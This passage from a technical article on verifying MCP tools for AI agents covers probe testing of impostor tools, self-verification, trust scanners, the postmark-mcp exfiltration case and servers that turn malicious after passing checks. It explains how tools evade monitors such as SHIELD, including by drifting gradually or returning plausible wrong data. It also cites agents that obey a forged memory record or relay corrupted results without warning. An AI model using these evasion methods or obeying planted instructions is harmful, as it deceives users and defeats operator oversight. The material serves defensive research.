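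The sample of probes has to be secret because an impostor with access to it could answer those probes correctly and misbehave on everything else. Chen and colleagues tested an impostor that copied the genuine tool on half of all inputs. ProbeID identified the genuine tool in all 160 trials when it used eight secret probes, but had to abstain every time when it used a fixed set that the impostor already had. Each check reveals some of the probes in the bank, so an impostor that records them could eventually collect enough to pass.

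Removing volatile fields can also hide changes that an impostor has made to them. In one set of cases with saved responses, keeping these fields raised the share of correct choices from 0.952 to 0.974. Some impostors had altered only a date or an identifier, which ProbeID normally deletes before comparing responses.

### How many probes does a reliable choice need?

Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is correct with probability at least 1 − δ when

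`m > (2/γ²) · ln(2N/δ)`

*N* is the number of candidates, and δ is the acceptable risk of a wrong choice. The margin γ is the smallest gap between an impostor's expected distance from the reference and the genuine tool's, so impostors are easier to distinguish when γ is larger. The genuine tool's distance can be above zero because some tools answer the same question differently each time.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. The average of *m* independent measurements between 0 and 1 differs from its true value by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). For *N* candidates, the probability that at least one average is this far off is at most *N* times that bound. If every average is within γ/2 of its true value, the genuine tool must be the nearest. Setting ε to γ/2 and the bound for all *N* candidates to δ gives the formula.

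Take one genuine tool and eight impostors, so that N = 9, and let δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then ln(360) ≈ 5.886.

| Margin γ | Calculation | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 × 5.886 ≈ 47.1 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 200 × 5.886 ≈ 1,177.2 | 1,178 |

A margin one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as many probes. The number of candidates affects the number of probes much less, and 90 candidates with a margin of 0.5 would need only 66. But every candidate has to receive all 66 probes, so the total would rise from 432 calls to 5,940.

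The operator doesn't usually know the margin in advance, because it depends on what the impostor does. The formula also assumes that the reference is trustworthy, that the genuine tool is among the candidates, and that the margin is positive on the inputs in use. It further assumes that the probes are random and that the result of one doesn't affect another, so it doesn't apply to tools that remember earlier calls.

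The last assumption fails when an author changes a tool on its own server, because no genuine copy remains to choose. This may be the most common case. ProbeID then has only one candidate, which it refuses if the candidate's average distance exceeds a threshold and otherwise accepts. The threshold is the trusted tool's distance from itself, measured at approval, plus an allowance for chance. For δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.06 with 512 probes and 0.24 with 32.

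Being able to abstain makes ProbeID less likely to select wrongly, but also less likely to reach a decision. Guaranteeing a correct selection rather than an abstention takes about four times as many probes, or 189 in the first row of the table. The risk δ also applies to all checks, including those in which ProbeID abstains, so if it decided only one check in ten, half of its decisions could be wrong without exceeding a 5% limit.

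### Experiments with impostors

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on saved responses from real web tools. They created impostors with identical descriptions by altering values in the responses or removing a field. With eight impostors for each genuine tool and at most 12 probes, ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6% of 450 cases. Methods that read only the descriptions were right in 11.1%, the same as guessing among nine candidates. In all 20 cases that ProbeID missed, at least one impostor matched the genuine tool on every available probe.

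This shows that responses can identify a tool when descriptions can't, but the impostors were easy to recognise. On a similar set of cases with four impostors, a crude comparison of each response's type and length had an accuracy of 0.927, compared with 0.952 for ProbeID. The experiment also used fixed probes and forced a choice in every case, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the 0.956 result. When Chen and colleagues applied thresholds based on the theory to the same 450 cases, ProbeID decided only 69 of them, all correctly.

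A second experiment used random probes, as the theory requires. Chen and colleagues recorded banks for 77 tools on four calculation and unit-conversion servers, then replaced the servers with altered versions. Ten of the altered tools gave an agent wrong values, and the banks contained probes that could reveal the change in eight of them. The following table shows how often, on average, ProbeID accepted these eight when the genuine tool was absent.

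| Probes | Exact comparison | Distance with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.154 | 0.807 |
| 32 | 0.006 | 0.750 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.552 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 512 | 0 | 0 |

Neither exact comparison nor comparison with partial credit refused a genuine tool. Exact comparison needed fewer probes because the altered converters changed one field among several. For instance, the altered density converter had an average distance of 0.883 under exact comparison but 0.177 with partial credit.

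Exact comparison does badly when responses contain harmless variation. In the tests with saved responses, Chen and colleagues added ten changing fields under names that ProbeID doesn't delete. The share of correct choices fell to 0.083 under exact comparison, but was still 0.950 under ProbeID's own distance. Exact comparison is therefore better suited to tools that always give the same answer to the same question, and partial credit to the rest.

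Small changes were harder to catch. In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues altered about one answer in 20 on 22 local tools, and ProbeID accepted 14 of the altered tools even after 512 probes. It presumably encountered many wrong answers, but they raised the average distance by at most 0.053, which is less than the allowance of 0.06. The earlier calculation, in which 59 probes were enough to find a fault on 5% of inputs, gives the chance of encountering a wrong answer, not the chance that ProbeID will reject the tool.

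Chen and colleagues then added a stricter rule that makes no allowance when ProbeID uses the whole bank. This rule refused every harmful replacement that the bank could distinguish from the genuine tool. With partial credit, it also refused every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers, including updates that added fields or reworded error messages. As with a changed digest, somebody has to review each refusal and record a new reference if the update is acceptable.

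### Eleven weeks of real tools

To find out how much real tools change, Chen and colleagues recorded responses from 59 tools on 16 published servers, then repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks, keeping every server at a fixed version. Sixteen tools gave different responses even when the calls were repeated immediately, so the researchers counted a tool as changed only if its later responses differed from its first ones by more than this normal variation would explain.

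Seven tools changed, none in a way that suggested malice. Three were weather tools whose data had changed, as weather data normally does. A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted from a distance of 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, probably because the service behind it had changed. The other three worded their error messages differently after Chen and colleagues reinstalled their servers at the same versions. Those servers depended on a library whose version was not fixed.

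These results give operators a reason to repeat test calls even when a server's version stays the same. However, an automatic check can still miss changes. When Chen and colleagues applied exact comparison with up to 32 probes to the final round, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had just one recorded probe, too few for any response to exceed the threshold.

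### Wrong values in completed tasks

In the most practically relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues gave altered tools to a working agent. They used 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a set of tests for agents that use MCP servers, and the language model Qwen2.5-32B. They repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find which values were wrong, and counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

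| | Altered tools, no check | Altered tools, ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results among the calls they could compare | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | 0 | 102 |
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Measured task success | 1.000 | 1.000 |

ProbeID refused nothing when the tools were genuine. Each condition had the same number of tainted tasks in all three of its runs, but 16 tasks on four servers are too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

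A model also gave each task a success score for how completely the agent had done it. Without ProbeID, the average score was slightly higher with altered tools that returned wrong values (7.89) than with genuine ones (7.75). The agent and the judge were the same model, and neither had the correct values to compare with. An operator who monitors only whether an agent appears to finish its work could easily miss a tool that returns plausible but wrong values.

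Two altered tools passed every check and produced all 20 of the remaining wrong results. One, `determinant`, does a calculation on a table of numbers that the agent has already stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used made-up names, so the genuine and altered tools both returned a message that no such table existed. The other, `convert_batch`, accepts a list of conversion requests. ProbeID's generator could produce only seven distinct probes for this nested format, and none used a type of conversion that the alteration affected.

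Both tools therefore had a distance of exactly zero on every probe in their banks. No number of repeats would have helped, but better probes could. A tester who understands `determinant` would first store a table with a known determinant and then ask for the result. For `convert_batch`, the tester could write at least one request for each type of conversion. Before relying on a pass, an operator should look at the recorded responses, because error messages show little about what the tool does when it works.

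### The cost and side effects of probing

Probing can require far more calls than the work it protects. In one run with genuine tools, the agent made 1,417 calls and ProbeID made 135,111, about 95 times as many. Recording the four banks beforehand had taken 76,174 calls. Local tools are fast enough for probing at this scale, as a check with 512 probes took about 0.66 seconds. But a check of a weather tool took about 4.2 minutes with only 96 probes, because each call went to an outside service. If the service charged for calls or limited them, the check might be too expensive or impossible to run.

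The operator can use far fewer probe calls. In the agent experiment, exact comparison with at most 32 probes used 8,412 probe calls instead of 126,428 and left eight tainted tasks instead of nine. Chen and colleagues ran this version only once and chose it after seeing earlier results, so the reduction in calls is more convincing than the small difference in tainted tasks. ProbeID can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear. In the third experiment, this version needed an average of eight probes to refuse local tools that altered every answer.

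Probes can also have side effects. Testing `archive_file` with 512 calls could move 512 of the user's files, and testing a tool that sends messages could send hundreds of them. Testers can't rely on an unfamiliar author's read-only hint to tell which tools are safe to probe. Even a harmless search sends its arguments to the server, so probes should contain invented data.

A sandbox solves most of these problems for local servers, and it also allows a meaningful comparison for tools that remember earlier calls. Chen and colleagues showed this with a tool that adds 1 to a running total at each call and an impostor that adds 2. When ProbeID reused the same copy of the server, the total had changed and even the genuine tool no longer matched its record, so ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When it started a fresh copy for each set of probes, it identified the genuine tool in all 30.

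An operator can't reset a remote server, so testing a tool that changes data there requires a test account or a trial mode that makes no real changes. Chen and colleagues recommend abstaining if neither is available. The operator should then treat the tool as unchecked, even if all the read-only tools on the same server have passed.

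## What does an answer from a verification tool prove?

Reading a tool's code or sending it hundreds of test calls takes time, so an agent may instead ask another tool or service for a verdict. The verdict is usually short. For example, `verify_capability` on the invented server reports only whether a statement about another tool is true. A reply of "true" could follow from a careful test, a glance at the description or no check at all, and the agent can't tell which from the reply.

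Such answers come from four sources.

| Source | Evidence available to it | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's own verification tool | Potentially everything, including the running code | The server's author | The author can make it return any answer |
| The agent's own model | Declarations and the results of earlier calls | The operator, though the server's author writes most of what the model reads | It can judge only whether the text is plausible and consistent |
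| An outside trust-rating service | Whatever the service has collected | The service's owner | The rating may be outdated, biased or about a different version |
| A checker that the operator runs | The code where it is readable, and the results of tests | The operator | It misses faults that its evidence or its rules don't cover |

The server's own tool could have the best evidence of the four, because it runs alongside the code in question, but its author has the most to gain from a false answer. The operator's checker avoids this conflict of interest but often has less evidence.

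### How much an answer should change a belief

A verdict of "it matches" is useful only if the verifier gives it more often for matching tools than for mismatched ones. The effect on one's belief follows from this formula:

`odds of a mismatch after the verdict = odds before × P("matches" | mismatched) / P("matches" | matching)`

The odds are the number of mismatched tools for each matching one. The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 0, the verifier never approves a mismatched tool, so its approval proves that the tool matches. If it is 1, the verifier approves both kinds at the same rate, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged.

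In a hypothetical catalogue of 1,000 tools, every server offers its own verification tool. The catalogue has 900 tools that match their declarations, 90 with honest errors and 10 that are deceptive. Self-verification catches 72 of the 90 tools with honest errors and raises no false alarms. It catches none of the deceptive tools, because their developers control the answers.

| | All tools | Approved tools |
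|---|---|---|
| Matching | 900 | 900 |
| Honest error | 90 | 18 |
| Deceptive | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 928 |

The verification tools approve all 900 matching tools and 28 of the 100 mismatched ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.28 for a mismatch. It lowers the odds of a mismatch from 100:900 to 28:900, and the probability from 10% to 28/928, or 3.0%.

This improvement is real, but it comes entirely from catching honest errors. Deceptive tools made up 10% of the mismatches before the check and make up 36% of those that remain. For deceptive tools alone, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 10 to 900, and an operator who mainly fears data theft learns nothing about that risk from the 1,000 answers.

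The result depends heavily on how many of the mismatches are deceptive. The next table varies that number and keeps everything else the same, with 100 mismatches in total and four out of five honest errors caught.

| Deceptive tools among the 100 mismatches | Approved tools | Mismatched share of approved tools | Deceptive share of those mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 920 | 2.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 928 | 3.0% | 36% |
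| 30 | 944 | 4.7% | 68% |
| 50 | 960 | 6.3% | 83% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because the surveys that compared code with descriptions didn't establish the developers' intentions. Even if self-verification caught all 90 honest errors in the original example, the 10 deceptive tools would still pass.

An honest author can't solve this by giving a more confident answer, because a dishonest author can give the same one. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares this to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they trust every seller equally and a seller gains nothing by investing in quality. Honest and dishonest sellers start to behave differently only when *c* > *g*, where *g* is the gain from a false claim and *c* is the cost of sustaining it through tests and repeated dealings. The argument is theoretical and includes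 no new measurements, but it explains the example well, because an author can make a server's own verification tool return a false "true" with about one line of code.

### When the server's own answer helps

Self-verification works best against honest errors, especially when the server computes the answer from its running code. One example is in *ai-memory 0.7.1*, a server that gives agents a long-term memory and whose source code is published on Docs.rs. Its `memory_capabilities` tool reports what the server can currently do, and the tool's `accept` argument selects the format of the report. A developer had written the tool's input schema by hand. The schema listed v1 and v2, with v2 as the default, but a later change to the code had added v3 and made it the default.

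According to a comment in the source, generating the schema from the code fixed this discrepancy as a side effect. An agent that read the old schema couldn't have learned about v3 from it, and would have expected a v2 report whenever it left the argument out. The hand-written text was out of date, which did little harm but is typical of the honest errors that a computed answer can catch.

The developers made a similar correction to the report itself. When the server ran as a web service, one field showed that a feature for reordering search results was on, while another showed that the component behind it was off. The developers changed the first field to show whether the component is actually running.

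The same file also shows the limits of this approach. The generated schema comes from a data structure that the code handling the calls doesn't use yet, so the schema and that code could still differ. The schema also became accurate partly by becoming vaguer, since it now accepts any text for `accept` and no longer lists the permitted values. The developers still write each tool's examples by hand, and they had to correct several that used arguments the code never reads. One of these, for `memory_verify`, passed a memory's identifier instead of a link's, although the tool checks signatures on the links between stored memories.

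### When it only repeats the declaration

`verify_capability` can mislead an agent with simple code. Suppose it compares the agent's statement about a tool with the server's declaration of that tool and returns "true" if they agree. When the agent asks whether `search_files` is read-only and works only on local files, it gets "true" because the server declared it so. This answer only repeats the declaration, so it doesn't reveal the upload.

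An operator can sometimes expose a verifier of this kind by asking about a known fault. For example, `archive_file` is labelled read-only, but running it in a sandbox shows that it moves a file. If `verify_capability` confirms that `archive_file` is read-only, it is probably copying the annotations, and the operator has no reason to trust its other answers. If it replies "false", the operator learns only that it doesn't simply copy annotations. A dishonest author could still program it to answer correctly about everything except the upload.

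Pelov says this is generally true of MCP, where conformance is "self-certified". No third party attests that a tool behaves as its schemas declare. If a client validates a tool's results, the outcome isn't shared with other clients, so they can't build up evidence about the tool.

Pelov distinguishes a declaration from a *contract*, which adds three commitments: a stable identity for the declared interface, a defined test of whether behaviour conforms to it, and a consequence when it doesn't. `verify_capability` provides none of these. If its answer turns out to be false, the agent can't show which version the answer was about, and the author faces no consequence.

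### The agent's own judgement

An agent without a verification tool can have its own model judge a tool from the tool's declaration. The model has no reason to deceive the user, but however carefully it reads, it has only the text the author wrote. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes a checker for the declarations that agents publish under Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents call one another. The paper acknowledges that a provider may pass the check with a harmless declaration and then behave maliciously.

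Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied models in a comparable position. Leong gave an agent a stored memory record that claimed special authority and ordered the agent to delete files. In some trials, Leong also told the model to examine the record before acting. The study first appeared in August 2026, but in October Leong repeated the trials with complete logs and withdrew the original interpretation of the main results. That interpretation had relied on a keyword search that mostly matched denials such as "no indication that this is fabricated".

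The design is relevant to tool declarations because the model had a claim and nothing else to check it against. Leong argues that a model can't verify such a claim from its content, because an attacker can write anything a genuine author could. By the same reasoning, a model can't tell from the words "Search local files by name" whether the code also uploads the query.

The corrected trials also show how unreliable a model's stated doubts can be. GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt about the forged record in 141 of 150 trials under one instruction, but in none under a longer instruction that ended by telling it to carry on with the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt in every trial with the forged record, but also in every trial with a harmless maintenance note, so its doubts didn't distinguish the two. Its doubts about the note may still have been justified, because Leong's scoring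 counted a remark that a record was unverifiable as doubt, and the note was arguably unverifiable too.

These figures come from stored records and requests to delete files, so they don't measure how well a model judges tools. But they suggest that an operator who relies on a model's judgement should test it on harmless declarations as well as suspicious ones, using the exact instruction the agent will receive.

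An agent may also accept a verdict that it has reason to doubt. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports experiments in which agents received corrupted results from web searches, other agents and code execution. The agents often adopted the false content, even on questions they answered correctly without the tool. Sometimes an agent questioned the result in its reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. Telling agents to verify results reduced the problem. A firmer safeguard for `verify_capability` is for the host to use ordinary code to decide how much weight each source gets, so that a reply of "true" can't unlock a tool by itself.

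### Outside trust ratings

An outside service doesn't share the server author's interest in approving the tool, but the usefulness of its answer depends on the information that comes with it. Glama's *check_tool_trust*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, shows the interface of one such service. According to its description, agents should use the service before installing or recommending an MCP tool, "to verify it is safe". It takes one argument, the name of the tool, server or agent, and returns a field called `result`. The schema includes no explanation of what that field contains.

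The interface doesn't show whether the ratings are any good, and the replies may be more detailed than the schema. But a name alone doesn't identify which server or version the agent is about to use. The agent also can't tell in advance whether `result` will include what the service examined or when. And the service is itself an unfamiliar tool whose description has an instruction to call it first. A poisoned tool posing as a check would have the same instruction.

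The Glama page also rates `check_tool_trust`, giving it 5 out of 5 for clarity of purpose and 3 out of 5 for how well the description discloses the tool's behaviour. A hurried reader could misinterpret these scores, which rate only the written description. A trust service that returned random numbers could earn the same scores with the same description.

Services can also disagree because they check for different things. ClawHub, the registry for skills used by the OpenClaw agent, runs three scanners on every skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares the scanners' results for 67,453 skills.

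- VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and looks mainly for known malware in the files.
- A static analyser looks for dangerous patterns in code and text.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector reviews a skill's instructions and declared capabilities for risks such as excessive permissions.

Of the skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry finally judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them, although it flagged about three-quarters of the 25,504 skills that the registry judged merely suspicious. An empty SkillSpector report therefore does not establish that a skill contains no malware.

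These counts can't show which scanner is right. The registry's verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' results, and Koc and colleagues don't treat them as ground truth. The disagreement seems robust, though. *After the Party* (2026), which covers 61,990 OpenClaw skills, counted 24,148 with at least one flag and only 446 with all three. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace and found only 33 that all five flagged. A single trust score would hide this disagreement, so an operator needs to know which scanners contributed to it and what each one examined.

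A rating service can also collude with a provider, and Mittal points out that both can profit until users have seen enough bad results to notice. Even without falsifying anything, a service can bias a rating by choosing easy tests. Users can partly protect themselves by comparing each service's ratings with their own later experience, but this works only for faults they can see. They would not see an upload like the one by `search_files`, so it would never count against the service.

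### A checker that the operator runs

Running the checker removes the conflict of interest, but the checker still needs good evidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified 31 real MCP servers to imitate tampering and recorded agents using them. They ran Cisco's mcp-scanner on the tool lists, using only its text-matching rules. The scanner flagged 15.9% of 731 malicious sessions and 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions.

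It therefore gave an all-clear to 84.1% of the malicious sessions and 83.7% of the rest, which makes the likelihood ratio

`0.841 / 0.837 ≈ 1.005`

An operator would have learned essentially nothing from this scanner's all-clear. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed what the server did but left its tool list identical, so a scanner that read only the list could not detect them. Many of the others escaped detection because they paraphrased the suspicious phrases in the scanner's rules.

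The comparison may make the scanner look slightly worse than it is. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if they observed the harmful effect, so the sessions they didn't count as malicious include some in which a tampered server did no harm. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct about the server. This choice doesn't affect the finding that the scanner missed 84% of attacks.

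A checker that reads the code, such as DCIChecker, can do far better. The earlier estimates imply that DCIChecker passes about 17% of mismatched tools and over 99% of matching ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.17. This ratio applies to the ordinary mismatches in its survey, and the ratio for tools designed to fool it is unknown.

Even an operator's own checker can become self-verification if the tool under test supplies all the evidence. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in a working research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents. For the year 1920, its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. The search had worked correctly, but the output didn't mention the limit.

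Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on such omissions, for example that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three language models judged whether the tool's output supported each answer. All three accepted every answer, but they rejected every one when the output included the missing facts. Better wording made little difference in a further set of cases, where agents had confused two kinds of identification number.

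A verifier that accepts every false answer has a likelihood ratio of at least 1, however it treats true ones, so its acceptance is no evidence that an answer is true. Jeffries then used 46 false answers that agents had written to test whether the models lacked facts or had received the wrong question. The table shows how often verifiers accepted these answers.

| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
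|---|---|---|
| "Is it supported?" | 96% | 61% |
| "Is it correct?" | 98% | 0% |

Neither change was enough alone. DCIChecker's results also depended on the wording of the question, but its model was given the code. In Jeffries's trials, a better question didn't help until the verifiers had evidence from outside the tool. The test covers one system and selected cases, so the zero doesn't mean that verifiers with the right facts never err. Still, the finding applies readily to `search_files`. A model that reads only the tool's responses will see correct lists of files and approve the tool, however the operator phrases the question.

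An operator also needs to know how often the checker is wrong. Before using a scanner's counts, Kraishan labelled 294 of its findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, along with 120 files in which it had found nothing. The scanner was accurate for narrow textual patterns but much less accurate for faults that depend on how the program uses the code. This difference would not have shown in a single overall accuracy figure. An operator can do the same with a smaller sample, which should include some files that the checker passed, because labelling only the flagged files would not show what it missed.

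### What a useful answer contains

In each of these failures, the answer was missing something. A more useful verification tool would return a short record instead of one word. For `search_files`, an operator's checker might return the following.

| Part of the answer | Invented example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version checked | Digests of the declaration and the installed package, with the launch settings | The verdict may be about another release, or another server with the same name |
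| Evidence | A sandbox run with network monitoring. The checker read the tool's own code but not its libraries | A repeated description looks the same as a test |
| Inputs tested | 60 searches over 20 invented files with English names | The user may assume that the test covered other inputs |
| Effects observed | Correct results in all 60 searches, and 60 connections to an undeclared address | The verdict may cover only the responses |
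| Date | 1 October 2026 | An old pass looks current |
| Verdict on each claim | "Finds files by name": matches. "Works only on local files": mismatch. "Handles Arabic names": unknown | One word covers claims that the checker never tested |

The host can automatically compare the digests in this record with those of the tool it is about to call, and discard the verdict if they differ. For a remote server, the host has no package to compare, so the date matters more. Mittal suggests that such records should expire, for example after 30 days, and that a new version should cancel earlier evidence. The second rule works only if the provider announces the new version.

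A dishonest author can falsify every field of such a record, but a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one because the record shows which test to repeat. If the record for `search_files` listed 60 searches without a network connection, a single sandbox run could disprove it. Mittal proposes that an independent tester act like a notary by signing a transcript of a public test that others can rerun and publishing it in a log that nobody can alter. Others could then discover a false result, though they might not detect a biased choice of tests.

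An author who knows the published inputs can prepare correct responses, as an impostor did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A tester can avoid this by publishing the inputs only after each check and drawing new ones for the next.

The option to answer "unknown" needs as much care as a verification tool's other answers. ProbeID abstains when the responses don't show which tool it is dealing with, but some other software returns what looks like an answer even when it has none. In ai-memory, if the server can't read its database, the capabilities report shows zero for counts such as the number of active rules. The developers did this so that a brief fault wouldn't make the whole report fail. An agent that reads the zero can't tell whether there are no rules or the server failed to count them.

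An "unknown" verdict can also get lost after the verifier returns it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that summaries and compressed memories often leave out that a claim is unverified, and that many models then approve risky actions more often. The host should therefore store the verdict in a separate field attached to the tool, where a summary of the conversation can't remove it. It should also treat "unknown" as a reason to withhold approval.

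## What can a tool still hide after passing every check?

Suppose a better-disguised version of `search_files` passes every check. Its declaration matches the pinned copy, a language model finds no mismatch in its code, several hundred probes return correct results, and an independent verifier approves it. The operator has good evidence about what the tool did during the checks, but the agent will use the tool afterwards, with real data and different requests.

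### The argument from finite observation

The reason for caution about any test before use can be set out in four steps.

1. A test observes a finite number of calls, which the tester makes at particular times and from a particular account.
2. What a tool does on a call can depend on the input, the time, the data it has stored and the identity of the caller.
3. For any finite record of good calls, there are therefore at least two possible tools that would have produced it. One goes on behaving well and the other doesn't.
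4. Passing the test is therefore compatible with different behaviour later.

More testing does not easily get around the first step. There are 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28, possible queries of 20 lowercase letters. A tester who tried a million every second would need more than 600 trillion years to test each one just once, at one moment.

The second step doesn't assume dishonesty. A weather tool's answers depend on the time, and a messaging tool may offer an administrator more than a guest. The third step is a matter of logic, since the second tool could match the first on every recorded call and differ on one that the tester never made. The argument doesn't imply that this second tool is likely.

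Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. The earlier calculation of how many probes are needed holds only if later calls resemble the probes, and a tester can't sample calls that haven't been made yet.

### When the code can settle the question

The first step fails if the operator has all the code that will run, the code can't change, and it is simple enough to analyse. For example, a tool might convert temperatures with the single line `return c * 9 / 5 + 32`. Without calling the tool, a reader can see that the formula is right for every number and that the code doesn't read the clock, store anything or contact other systems.

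Larger programs are harder to check. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Many programs are still simple enough for a person or an analysis tool to reach a firm answer, but a dishonest author has an incentive to write one that is too complex to check.

The other two conditions, that the code includes the libraries and that it stays the same while the server runs, often fail even for local servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that load code at run time, in one scenario from an outside network address. The tool's behaviour then changes, but the digest of the operator's pinned package stays the same.

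A remote server normally fails all three conditions, since the operator can't confirm which program it runs and the author can replace that program between calls. Even an accurate repository is incomplete evidence. *Exposed by Design* points out that source code can't show how a particular deployment is configured or whether its access controls work in practice.

Testing is still useful because probes that resemble ordinary use have a fair chance of finding unintentional errors. Tests also make deception harder, because a tool built to deceive has to do its advertised job and hide anything else it does. They can make later misbehaviour less likely, but they can't rule it out.

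### A change after approval

The best-known case of a tool that became malicious after a harmless start is `postmark-mcp`, a server that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. The security company Koi disclosed it in September 2025. A developer had copied the code of Postmark's own server and published it under the same name on npm, a public catalogue of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 then added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The server's response to the assistant showed only that each email had been sent.

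Postmark's *Security Alert* confirms the 15 clean versions and the hidden copies, and says the company had no part in the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

The scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, but it assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, though this one apparently turned much sooner. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean period lasted only about two days, so the 15 good versions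 were weaker evidence of reliability than their number suggests.

Pinning the package at an earlier version would have kept out the update until somebody reviewed it. Pinning the declaration wouldn't have helped, since Koi found that the added line was the only change. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) adds that installing Postmark's genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack. These precautions require a package to pin or a genuine source to compare it with. The owner of a remote server could make the same change without publishing a new version.

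A registry is badly placed to catch a tool that turns malicious after approval. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of 49 attacks to the part of an MCP system that could first prevent it and to another that could contain it. It names the registry as the part that could first prevent this attack, but a registry can check only what the tool's author submits. The later behaviour becomes visible in the host, while the tool is running.

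### Agents and servers that turn

Most of the same researchers measured how agents cope with such a change. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, built servers that return honest results for a set number of calls and altered results from then on. If *r* is the honest result of call *t* and *N* is the point at which the server turns, the agent receives

`r if t < N, and an altered version of r if t ≥ N`

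Any test that stops before call *N* gets only honest results. The researchers combined nine kinds of alteration with four fields (finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories) and wrote ten tasks for each combination, 360 in all. They ran six models as agents: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer used the false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. They excluded sessions in which the agent never received an altered result.

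The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the remaining sessions, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then added a monitor called SHIELD between the agent and the server, with no access to the correct answers. It records the features of normal responses during the honest period, including their fields, sizes and ranges of values, and blocks later responses that differ too much. With SHIELD, the success rate fell to 42.7%.

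The monitor's usefulness depended on whether the alteration left a trace, as these averages for four of the nine kinds show.

| What the server did after turning | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Left out instructions for handling the data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Reversed the meaning of a result | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Shifted values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Returned genuine data about the wrong thing | 90.6% | 74.0% |

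Genuine data about the wrong company or repository looks normal in every respect that SHIELD measures. Withheld data was even harder to remedy. SHIELD could detect an empty response and stop the agent from retrying forever, but it couldn't supply the missing data, so that attack's success rate hardly changed. SHIELD was also less effective for code repositories, whose long and varied responses make it harder to say what is normal. It cut the attack success rate there only from 70.0% to 64.7%, compared with 70.6% to 26.8% for web browsing.

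Rostamzadeh and colleagues take the high success rates as direct evidence that the honest period makes the agent less cautious. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they report no results for servers that misbehaved from the first call, and the agents might have accepted the same false values straight away. The distinction matters little to an operator who relies on checks before use, because a server that is honest at first passes those checks either way.

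Attempts to make the agent leak secrets mostly failed. One kind of attempt succeeded in at most 11.4% of sessions with any model, but another succeeded in 54.8% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.8. This is only partly reassuring, because `search_files` and `postmark-mcp` receive the data in normal use and can leak it without manipulating the agent.

SHIELD also raised false alarms on an average of 7.7% of honest calls. If these errors were independent, about 70% of sessions with 15 honest calls would include at least one false alarm (1 − 0.923^15 ≈ 0.70). Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but an operator would still have to deal with many interruptions.

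A monitor of this kind also needs to start while the server is still behaving correctly, because a server that misbehaves from the beginning can corrupt the record of normal behaviour. An attacker who behaves well long enough to pass the initial checks therefore gives the monitor a better baseline. But a server that changes slowly enough may never cross the threshold. All four fields mainly involved reading data, so the experiment does not show how agents would fare with tools that place orders or delete files.

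### Effects that never appear in a response

A tool can also do harm from the first call without altering its answers. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) studied this with signed software in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. There, the publisher signs the complete package, including its code and libraries, which is much more than the tool definitions signed in ETDI. A valid signature shows who published the package and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the code does with the data it receives. The signature also covers any hidden routine that was in the package when it was signed.

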